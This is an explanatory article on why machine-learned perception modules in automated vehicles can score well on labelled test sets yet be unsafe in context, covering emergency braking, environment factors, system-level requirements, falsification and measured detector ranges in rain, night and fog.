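# Why perception modules fail in context: environment factors, test-set scores and system-level analysis

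## Perception modules, control loops and labelled test sets

A perception module is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into estimates about its surroundings. In a car, the data may be camera images or radar echoes, and a typical estimate is that another car is 40 metres ahead. Engineers usually build these modules by machine learning. They fit a neural network to many examples labelled with the correct answers, rather than writing rules for recognising a car. Other software, the controller, uses the estimates to brake, steer or accelerate.

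Engineers can judge a perception module by running it on recorded data and counting its mistakes, or by putting it into the machine and checking whether the machine behaves safely. The two results may disagree, because the harm from a mistake depends on the speed, the distance, the light, and how the rest of the machine responds to a wrong estimate.

An automatic emergency brake is a convenient example because it has few parts and a simple purpose. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), required the device in future cars in a 2024 rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes a system that detects an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

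### One cycle of an emergency brake

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia built a computer model of emergency braking in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle (*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, 2017). One cycle of the model runs as follows.

1. **Sensors.** Light from the road enters a camera, and out comes a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Each pixel consists of three colour values between 0 and 255, so the picture amounts to 1.8 million numbers. A radar with a range of 30 metres separately measures the distance to the obstacle.
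2. **Perception module.** The picture goes into a neural network. The output is a label, "car" or "no car", with a score for how confident the network is. Beyond the radar's 30 metres, this label is the only sign of an obstacle that the brake has.
3. **Controller.** The inputs are the car's own speed, the obstacle's speed, the distance, and whether there is an obstacle at all. From these the controller works out, among other things, the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. It then selects one of four modes: safe (do nothing), warning (alert the driver), braking, or collision mitigation, which means full braking when a crash is already unavoidable.
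4. **Vehicle.** The braking command goes in, and a new speed and position come out.
5. **Next picture.** The camera takes it from the new position, and the cycle starts again.

A car at 25 mph covers about 11.2 metres per second, so with an obstacle 40 metres ahead the time to collision is about 3.6 seconds. If one cycle takes a tenth of a second and the car does not brake, the obstacle is 38.9 metres away in the next picture. The car therefore loses about a metre of braking room if the module misses the obstacle in a single picture, and about 11 metres if the module misses it for a full second.

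This arrangement is a closed loop because the module's output changes the car's motion, which changes the module's next input. Tests on recorded video have no such loop, since the next frame is always the one the camera originally took, however badly the module performs. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call this open-loop testing and note a practical advantage, which is that developers can run many versions of the perception software on the same raw data.

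A self-driving car's perception system is larger than the one in the braking model. Hoss and colleagues describe a typical set-up in which cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that combines their data into a "world model", usually a list of the surrounding road users. The planning software works from that list, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the planned path will not take them into account.

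### Training and scoring on labelled data

To train a module, engineers collect sensor data and label each item with the correct answer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to those answers. The engineers keep some of the data for testing, because a network can do well on the images it was trained on without doing well on new ones. For one experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to tell "cow" from "not cow" using 1,000 road images from a driving simulator. They trained it on 80 per cent of the images and held back the other 20 per cent. The network labelled 95 per cent of the held-back images correctly.

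A labelled test set is a collection of labelled examples held back from training, which engineers use to score a module on its own. When the module answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a car is present, it can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a car that the module misses. A false positive is a car that the module reports where there is none, which Hoss and colleagues call a ghost object. The error rate is the total number of false positives and false negatives divided by the number of examples in the test set.

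A confusion matrix gives the same counts in full, showing how often each true state leads to each possible output. The example below uses invented figures for a test set of 1,000 images.

| | Output "car" | Output "no car" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car in the image** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **No car in the image** | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| **Total** | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The module produces 20 false negatives and 30 false positives, so the error rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent. Recall is the share of real cars that the module detects, which is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of its "car" outputs that are correct, which is 180 out of 210, or about 86 per cent.

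The error rate alone can mislead. On a test set with only 50 cars in 1,000 images, a module that always outputs "no car" would also have an error rate of 5 per cent, but its recall would be zero. The two kinds of error also have different consequences for a brake. A false negative can mean that the car does not brake for an obstacle, while a false positive can make it brake when the road ahead is clear and other traffic is close behind. NHTSA therefore included a test for false activation in its rule alongside the collision tests. Engineers can trade one error against the other by changing the threshold, which is the minimum confidence score at which the module outputs "car". With a lower threshold, the module detects more real cars but also produces more false positives.

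Under UL 4600, a voluntary US safety standard for autonomous products, manufacturers should provide at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence about perception, according to Hoss and colleagues, who worked from its voting draft. In the table, these rates are 10 per cent (20 out of 200) and 3.75 per cent (30 out of 800). A two-by-two table has no cell for some mistakes, such as detecting a cyclist correctly but estimating the cyclist's speed as too low. All these measures are averages over whatever images the test set contains, which limits what they can show about safety.

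### Pixels, environment factors and the operational design domain

Environment factors are describable properties of a situation. In driving, they include dusk, rain, a wet bend, or a lorry 40 metres ahead. The camera network in the braking model receives 1.8 million colour values rather than these factors. Dusk and rain affect those values, as does everything else in view.

No one could find a module's failures by searching through every possible picture. Dreossi and colleagues note that there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible pictures of this size, a number with over four million digits, and nearly all of them are meaningless noise. So the researchers described their road scene by three factors, each running from 0 to 1: the other car's position from left to right, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. A program turns any three values into a picture. Setting all three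 to 0 gives a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and setting them all to 1 gives a bright picture with the car far away on the right. Searching through three numbers is feasible, and it describes each failure in terms an engineer can use, such as "dark, and in the middle of the road".

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software toolkit for such searches, makes the same distinction between the concrete features that enter a module and the "semantic" features of the scene. Somebody has to choose the factors for this simplified description, and a list of three leaves out the colour of the car, dirt on the lens and much else. Two pictures with identical factor values can therefore differ in their pixels, and a module may get one right and the other wrong.

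Engineers and regulators also use environment factors to say where an automated vehicle may drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE. The definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives as one example a vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

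A domain like that is useful only if the vehicle stays within it. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must therefore operate safely inside the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then hand over to a driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk. It will often have to detect the change using the same sensors that the conditions are impairing. For example, fog degrades the camera images that a system might have to use to recognise fog.

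International rules now include the concept. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a global regulation on automated driving (UN News, 2026). The draft requires manufacturers to describe the domain by its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A parallel regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale was still a draft that summer. A United Nations notice dated 30 July gave governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026).

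### Requirements on the whole system

Sidley also quotes the draft's rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is a system-level requirement, meaning that it constrains what the vehicle does without specifying how its perception module should perform. Such requirements are much easier to write than a specification of perception itself, because no one has a complete definition of which arrangements of pixels constitute a car.

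For a computer to check the requirement, it needs an exact form. Researchers often use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The requirement for the emergency brake is

G (distance > 0)

The G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment of the run", so the formula requires the distance to the obstacle to always be greater than 0. A run either satisfies the formula or violates it, so a car that stops ten metres short and one that stops ten centimetres short get the same result. Engineers can tell them apart by the robustness value, which measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. For this formula, it is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run.

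The car is again travelling at 25 mph with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, and we record the distance between them once a second for four seconds. In the first run, the module detects the obstacle at once and the car brakes steadily, slowing by 3 metres per second each second. In the second run, the module never detects the obstacle and the car doesn't brake.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness value |
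|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance with braking (metres) | 40.0 | 30.3 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Distance without braking (metres) | 40.0 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 6.5 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

The first value is positive, so that run is safe, with 19.2 metres to spare. The second is negative, so that run violates the requirement. The distance can be negative only because the calculation lets the car drive on through the obstacle, and it would be further below zero after a fifth second. Once a collision has happened, the sign of the value is therefore more informative than its size.

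*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses a stricter requirement as its example, that the car *always* stay at least 2 metres away from obstacles. Under this requirement, the two runs would score 17.2 and −6.7. The score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that comes within a metre of an obstacle for an instant gets the same score as one that stays that close for ten seconds. The paper also lists alternative measures that replace the minimum with averages or smoothed versions, but each has drawbacks.

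Falsification is the search for a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the system violates its requirement. If a small change in the scene lowers the robustness value, further changes in that direction are worth trying. Dreossi and colleagues used the VERIFAI toolkit to test a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to start changing lanes at 15 metres. The requirement was to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. In one counterexample, the broken-down vehicle was orange and stood behind the cones. The network failed to detect the cones against it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed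 into the vehicle.

A counterexample proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none proves much less, since it may have stopped too early or varied the wrong factors. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for models as complex as theirs.

In two runs with their emergency brake, the network made the same kind of mistake with opposite results. In the first, the car started at 25 mph with the obstacle 40 metres ahead. The network missed the obstacle and the car collided with it, giving a robustness value of −24.60. In the second, the car started at 28 mph with the obstacle 50 metres ahead and stayed clear, giving a value of 9.93. The researchers class the network's error in this second run as benign.

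Tests of production cars suggest that conditions matter outside simulation too. The US rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians by day and in darkness (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles in which the systems struggled at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The carmakers' association, which is suing to block the rule, calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). The preliminary tests covered whole vehicles, so a poor result at high speed may come from the brakes or the controller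 as much as from perception.

The claim examined here is that a perception module's safety depends on environment factors and on how the rest of the system responds to its errors. The same module, with the same test-set score, can therefore be adequate in one situation and dangerous in another.

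## Why a test-set score cannot show that a perception module is safe

### No definition of "pedestrian" in pixels

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The answer is yes or no, usually with a counterexample if it is no. For the emergency brake, the system is the camera, network, controller and car; the environment is the road with its obstacle; and the property is that the distance between the car and the obstacle stays above zero.

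The perception module on its own is much harder to treat this way, because there is no complete definition of a pedestrian or a car in terms of pixels. A definition of a pedestrian would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a person whose legs show beneath a parked van, but exclude a person on a poster. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories, and that people also need examples to define them.

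Engineers train these modules from examples for this reason, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts not needing an explicit specification as an advantage of the method. But the lack of a specification makes it harder to argue that the trained module is safe. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and software, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods that the standard recommends and found that, without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods remained usable, even assuming engineers could read the network's inner workings.

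In practice, a labelled dataset replaces the missing specification, but it covers only the inputs it contains rather than every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept this substitute, because dangerous cases tend to be rare and the dataset may contain few of them. The inputs can also become different from those in the dataset after the vehicle goes into service.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose to "change the problem" by writing a system-level requirement instead, such as a minimum distance from any object. The requirement "Do not hit anyone" still refers to people, but as bodies at positions on the road. A simulator tracks these bodies and their positions, so a program can check the requirement without interpreting pixels.

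Other researchers have kept the property at the level of the module but taken the definition of what it should recognise from another source. In *CAMUS* (2019), the simulator that generates the images also defines what counts as a pedestrian. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a decoder, a function that turns a description of the scene into an image, and checks the perception network over whole ranges of scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise an object such as a stop sign and uses it as the specification for the first. All of these make a proof possible, but its value depends on whether the definition is right. Two networks trained on similar data may well miss the same faded sign, and the proof would not reveal the error.

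Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, sets the two kinds of claim side by side in symbols. The first is

E, M ⊨ P

which means that the model M has the property P in the environment E. Here M can be a whole car and E its surroundings, with traffic, roads and pedestrians. The second is

D, M ⊨ P

where M is the learned model alone and D is the data, including data that the model has yet to meet. A test-set score is evidence for a claim of the second kind. To extend it beyond the test set, someone has to describe the unseen data, and Wing observes that the assumptions in that description may be the same ones that went into building the model. She also asks how a property proved for a component "lifts" to the system around it, and leaves the question open.

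There are three reasons a test-set score cannot show that a perception module is safe. The score averages over conditions, gives every error the same weight, and comes from images that the module had no part in producing.

### Averages over day and night

Suppose that a module labels 98 per cent of daytime images correctly but only 60 per cent of night-time images. On a test set that is 95 per cent daytime, its score is

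0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

With 1,000 images, that means 19 errors among the 950 daytime images and 20 among the 50 night images, so more than half of the errors come from a twentieth of the images. The module would get 79 per cent of images right in a taxi that splits its time equally between day and night, and 60 per cent in one that works only at night.

The score can even rise while the module becomes more dangerous. If retraining raises the daytime figure to 99 per cent but lowers the night-time figure to 45 per cent, the overall score rises to 96.3 per cent, and an engineer who compares the two versions by score alone will choose the one that misses more at night.

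The figures here are invented, but real networks show gaps of this sort. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports very different performance in bright and dark conditions for a network that guides taxiing aircraft. Night images can also be much scarcer than one in twenty. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) took 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of road images, and tagged them automatically by brightness, contrast and other simple signals. Two frames counted as night and three as glare. A random sample of 200 of these frames contained no night frames, so a score on that sample would have given no evidence about driving in the dark.

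### The same error at two speeds

The score also treats a missed car as one error, whatever the speed and distance. To see what this leaves out, take a car moving at speed *v*. After the module first detects an obstacle, there is a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes take effect, and in that time the car covers *v·t*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Coming to a stop takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v/2*, which adds *v²/(2a)*. The total is

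stopping distance = *v·t* + *v²/(2a)*

The table uses a half-second delay and, for hard braking, a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance, dry | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | 19.5 m | 29.1 m |
| 26.8 m/s (60 mph) | 13.4 m | 51.3 m | 64.7 m | 103.2 m |

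Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the module detects obstacles reliably only up to 40 metres away. At 30 mph on a dry road, the car stops with about 20 metres to spare. At 60 mph it is still moving at 18.6 m/s, or about 42 mph, when it reaches the obstacle. The highest speed at which 40 metres is enough is about 46 mph on the dry road and 36 mph on the wet one. The module, its errors and its score are the same in every case. Rain can degrade the image, and it also increases the distance at which the module has to detect an obstacle.

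*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a real car. It plots the module's confidence in detecting a stop sign partly blocked by a person against a stopping distance of 19 metres at 25 mph. The formula with the dry-road figures gives 14.5 metres at that speed, so the study must assume a slower reaction or gentler braking. Such assumptions about the rest of the car partly determine whether a late detection counts as dangerous.

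Errors can also come too late to matter. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, studied a camera system that detects other aircraft and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. For each state *s*, meaning the positions and speeds at one moment, they estimated the future risk ρ(*s*, ε) that follows from a perception error ε. They then weighted the state by

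*w*(*s*) = max ρ(*s*, ε) − ρ(*s*, 0)

which is the risk after the worst error minus the risk after no error. If a collision is seconds away and nothing can prevent it, both terms are high and the weight is close to zero. The highest weights went to states with just enough time to avoid a collision, provided that the system detected the other aircraft.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In a simpler example from the same work, a controller balances a pendulum that leans 0.2 radians from the vertical. Estimates of 0.4 and 0 are both wrong by 0.2, so a standard error measure penalises them equally. But the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical if the estimate is 0.4, whereas it does nothing if the estimate is 0, and the pendulum keeps falling.

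Corso and colleagues used these risks to choose the training images and to penalise errors. Across 1,000 simulated encounters, this led to 37 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than ordinary training. Choosing the images this way gave a 33 per cent reduction on its own. The method does not guarantee safety, but the experiment suggests that training for accuracy alone leaves avoidable near mid-air collisions.

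Finally, the order of the errors matters. At ten frames per second and 60 mph, ten missed frames in a row reduce the room for braking by 26.8 metres. Ten misses scattered over a minute each reduce it by at most 2.7 metres, and often not at all, because the module detects the same car a tenth of a second later. Both cases count as ten errors on a test set of separate images.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain why runs of errors are more common in some conditions than in others. They say that if rain makes the module misjudge the position of an oncoming car, the errors in successive frames can be treated as independent, but if the cause is the car's reflective paint, the same error will keep recurring while the car is in view. For a module that gets one frame in ten wrong, the chance that ten given frames of a car are all wrong is one in ten billion if its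 errors are independent, but one in ten if it always fails on one car in ten and never on the others.

### Errors that change the next picture

In a closed loop, an error also changes what the module sees next. Corso and colleagues write the probability of the next state *s′* as

*T*(*s′* | *s*, *g*(*s* + ε))

Here *g* is the controller and *s* + ε is the module's estimate of the state, so the error ε affects the next state. In a recorded test set, by contrast, the driver of the recording car determined where every picture was taken.

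Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane most of the time. A car that steers by a learned estimate of its position may drift to the edge after one bad estimate, and the road looks unlike most of the training pictures from there. Suppose the module is wrong in 1 per cent of pictures from the middle of the lane and 90 per cent of those from the edge. Suppose also that every wrong estimate puts the car at the edge for the next picture and every correct one returns it to the middle. If one test picture in a thousand comes from the edge, the error rate on the test set is about 1.1 per cent.

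Now let the module steer. Call the share of time at the edge *x*. The car is at the edge whenever the previous estimate was wrong, so in the long run

*x* = 0.01 × (1 − *x*) + 0.90 × *x*

which gives *x* = 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. The error rate while driving is also 9.1 per cent, more than eight times the rate on the test set, and the errors come in runs of ten on average. The numbers are extreme and a real car doesn't jump between two positions, but the example shows how a state that hardly features in the test set can dominate on the road.

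Feedback can also help correct errors. An obstacle takes up more of the picture as the car approaches, so a module that misses it at 60 metres may detect it at 40. Whether errors correct themselves or build up depends on the module and the controller together. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore analyses the two as one system and derives a condition under which the vehicle's motion stays stable despite random perception errors.

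In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi connected the cow-detecting network described earlier to an emergency brake in a driving simulator, and found positions, orientations and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision. They then retrained the network in two different ways, adding images it had misclassified to the training data. Both new versions scored about 92 per cent on held-back images. With both, the car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed because the network detected it earlier. The simulation showed that retraining had made the car safer but had not prevented the collision. An engineer would have learned neither of these things from the 92 per cent score.

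### Expected harm in one expression

The three effects fit into a single sum. Take an encounter with an obstacle as the unit, and let *m* be the module:

expected harm = Σ_c P(c) × Σ_s P_m(s | c) × Σ_e P_m(e | s, c) × H(c, s, e)

- *c* is the condition, such as a wet road at night, and P(c) is how often it occurs where the vehicle drives.
- *s* is the state at the start of the encounter, including speed, distance and position in the lane. The subscript in P_m(s | c) is there because the module's earlier errors affect which states the vehicle gets into.
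- *e* is the pattern of errors during the encounter, for example ten misses in a row, or no errors at all.
- H is the harm to expect from that pattern in that state and condition, given the rest of the vehicle.

The error rate on a test set is a much simpler sum. It uses the frequencies of conditions and states in the test set instead of their real frequencies, counts single errors instead of patterns, and sets the harm of every error to 1.

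Two invented modules show how far the sums can differ. Module A is the one from the day-and-night example, but a failure now means not detecting an obstacle while it is more than 40 metres away. Module A fails in 2 per cent of daytime encounters and 40 per cent of night-time encounters. Module B fails in 3.9 per cent of encounters both by day and at night. After a failure, either module still detects the obstacle at 40 metres, so on a dry road the car stops in time at 30 mph but crashes at 60 mph. In use, 30 per cent of encounters happen at night.

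| | Score on a 95% daytime test set | Crashes if half of all encounters are at 60 mph | Crashes if all are at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Module A** | 96.1% | 6.7% of encounters | none |
| **Module B** | 96.1% | 1.95% of encounters | none |

At mixed speeds, module A's crash rate is 0.5 × (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%) = 6.7%. This is more than three times module B's rate, although both modules have the same score. Neither crashes in a vehicle that keeps to 30 mph. The example leaves out feedback by giving both modules the same mix of states.

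Harm can also occur without any perception error. Dreossi and colleagues simulated variations on a March 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid an autonomous car and a left-turning car from each other until just before impact. A module that reports only what is visible could get every frame right in such a case without preventing the crash.

Salay and colleagues reach a similar sum by working down from the requirement on the whole vehicle. For each dangerous situation, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, they multiply the exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation), the misperception rate (how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs there) and the crash rate (how often such a sequence ends in a crash). The misperception rate is a weighted sum over conditions such as rain and light. Adding up the products for all dangerous situations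 gives a limit on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical values to a model of this type. The car is always in one of eight states: fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, braking for a hazard or not. An accident counts as serious above 15 m/s and as minor below that. The car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. With the paper's parameters, an overlooked hazard leads to late detection or an accident after 0.8 seconds on average in fast driving between intersections, and after 2.9 seconds in slow driving at an intersection. How often the car moves from one state to another is taken from recordings of human drivers, so the model captures how the consequences of errors differ between states, but not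 how a module's own errors would change how often those states occur.

### The case for testing the module on its own

Component tests are cheap, and the same images give the same result every time. If the module misses pedestrians at night, the fault is in the module, whereas a crash of the whole vehicle could also come from the controller or the brakes. Engineers can also divide the test set by condition and report a score for each one. These practical advantages may make testing the rest of the vehicle seem unnecessary.

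Dividing the test set does deal with averaging, as long as someone has thought of the right conditions and there are enough images for each. Salay and colleagues give a formula for the second part. If a module makes a given error in a share *m* of *N* test images, the upper limit on its true rate, at 99 per cent confidence, is roughly

*m* + 2.58 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*)

In the day-and-night example, the daytime error rate is 2 per cent, with an upper limit of 3.2 per cent. The night-time rate is 40 per cent, and its upper limit is much further away, at 58 per cent, because there are only 50 night-time images. The formula is unsuitable for fewer than about 30 images. It also fails when a test finds no errors, because the margin is then zero however small the test. A module that misses 6 per cent of cars would still make no mistakes on 50 images about one time in twenty.

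The number of parts also grows quickly. Five levels of light, four kinds of weather, six distances and ten types of obstacle make 1,200 combinations. Testing each with 100 images would take 120,000 labelled images.

One way to test with fewer images is to pick those that matter most. Hüger ranked his frames by risk, giving the most weight to pedestrians near vehicles, where they may be partly hidden, and to night scenes. Among the 200 top-ranked frames, 98.5 per cent contained what he calls a critical failure, compared with 34.0 per cent of a random sample. Much of that difference follows from the definition, because a failure counted as critical only if the frame belonged to one of the risk categories. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to none, so a random sample could be expected to reach about 37 per cent at best. The detector was also very weak and missed 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians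 in the random sample. Hüger's rule that every result should state which conditions have too little data is more useful. Even the ranked selection contained only two night frames, because there were no others to select.

Component tests can also partly account for how dangerous errors are. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that weights errors in detecting objects and lanes by the risk they pose, since a system with high precision and recall can still make errors that lead to severe accidents. Salay and colleagues count only the errors that are dangerous in a given situation, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres. But that distance has to come from an analysis of the vehicle. By the stopping-distance formula, 20 metres is about right for 30 mph on a dry road and far too short for 60 mph. Testing for long runs of errors requires recorded sequences instead of single images, and engineers have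 to work out how long a run the controller can tolerate. They can derive such limits from the system-level requirement and then test the module against them, which makes the component test much more informative.

Recorded data cannot show how often a perception module's own errors will lead the car into particular situations. If engineers suspect that the car may drift to the edge of its lane, they can collect pictures from there and measure the module's error rate on them. That gives them P_m(e | s, c) for individual frames, but not P_m(s | c), which depends on how often this module's errors will bring the car to the edge. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by adding a subscript for the component in use to the probability of each frame. They expect the frequency of driving situations to change little when engineers replace one component with another, unless the driving software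 takes the component's weaknesses into account, for example by avoiding busy roads. That is plausible for how often a car turns left, but much less so for how often it brakes late or strays from the centre of its lane. To find those frequencies, engineers have to let the module's output control the vehicle, in simulation or on a test track, or model how its errors affect the vehicle's motion.

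## How conditions change detector performance, and how well scores predict driving

The examples so far used invented error rates for day and night. To measure real ones, researchers have to photograph the same object from many distances while changing only the weather or the light. For *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), Jiang, Shi and colleagues did this on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce artificial rain.

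### Detection range in rain and darkness

From their car, they took 1,231 pictures of a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. They then ran published detectors on the pictures without retraining. A detector is a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score.

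A detector's confidence score becomes unsteady at long range. In a motorway recording, the YOLOX detector gave the car ahead a confidence of 0.90 or more at close range, but beyond 70 metres the confidence fluctuated and at times fell as low as 0.24. With a threshold of 0.4, the car would be detected in some frames and missed in others. Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which detection meets a chosen standard of reliability. Jiang and colleagues calculate it in four steps.

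1. **Score each picture.** They multiply the confidence by the overlap between the detector's box and the true box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete miss.
2. **Model the mean.** They fit a smooth curve to the scores against distance.
3. **Model the variance.** A statistical test finds the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes. Between two such distances, they treat the scatter as constant and calculate its standard deviation.
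4. **Find the cut-off.** They assume that the scores at each distance follow a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and calculate

PCD = the greatest distance *x* at which P(score at *x* > *y*) > *p*

The user chooses the minimum score *y* and the required probability *p* of exceeding it. Suppose *y* is 0.5 and two detectors each have a mean score of 0.6 at 60 metres. The detector with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores above 0.5 about 98 per cent of the time, while the one with a standard deviation of 0.2 does so only 69 per cent of the time. If *p* is 0.9, only the first detector is reliable at 60 metres. If *p* is 0.5, both are reliable, because only the mean matters at that probability. Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for emergency braking, where detecting a pedestrian early matters more than certainty, and high thresholds for tasks such as fast lane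 keeping, where a false positive could destabilise the car's planning.

They also average the distance over a range of thresholds. The table gives these averages for the red saloon, in metres.

| Detector | Clear daylight | Rainy daylight | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deformable DETR** | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| **Grounding DINO** | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
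| **YOLOX** | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| **DyHead** | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| **GLIP** | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Daytime rain shortened the average detection distance by 7 to 45 per cent, depending on the detector. On the rainy night, the distance was 12 to 93 per cent shorter than on the rainy day. Deformable DETR had the longest distance in clear daylight and the shortest on the rainy night, while GLIP went from last place to first. An engineer who compared the five detectors only on clear daytime images would have chosen Deformable DETR, even though it almost stopped working on the rainy night.

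Detection distances for the dummy pedestrian were much shorter, between 13.5 and 27.4 metres in clear daylight. Streetlights increased the distance for the car with four of the five detectors, but reduced it for the pedestrian with all five. GLIP's average distance for the pedestrian fell from 24.2 to 13.6 metres. The test used only one dummy on one track, so this may depend on where the light fell.

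Standard scores did not reflect some of these differences. On the rainy night, DyHead's average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, was 0.144 and GLIP's was 0.133. Yet GLIP's average distance for the car was 16 metres longer, because its confidence scores were higher and steadier. Still, the new measure and the standard ones broadly agreed in 11 of the study's 16 experiments.

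The exact distances deserve some caution. The five detectors date from 2021 to 2024. For each picture the researchers used only the most confident box with the right label, so the results reveal little about ghost objects. A detector that tends to give low confidence scores also gets a shorter distance, even if its boxes are accurate. The paper gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour in one place and as 20 and 40 in another, so nobody can tie the losses to a particular rainfall rate.

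### Fog, obstructions and altered signs

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers more factors, mostly in simulation. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores. They counted a run as unsafe if the average had not reached 0.75 by the assumed stopping distance of 25.55 metres, or if it later dropped below that.

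The first set of runs combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, making 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 added more extreme weather, trees, bushes, graffiti and other alterations to the sign. Among the weather factors, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects, and the detectors did worst in thick fog at night.

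The study describes several failures in detail, five of which are in the table.

| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Parked ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, night with cloud, rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Sign with altered colour, contrast and texture, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
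| Same altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone made detection far too late. Adding night, cloud, rain and fog delayed it by only about two metres more. The altered sign caused a different kind of failure, in which confidence repeatedly rose and fell as the car approached in clear weather. The researchers selected these runs as illustrations, so the table shows how late detection can be, but not how often it is that late.

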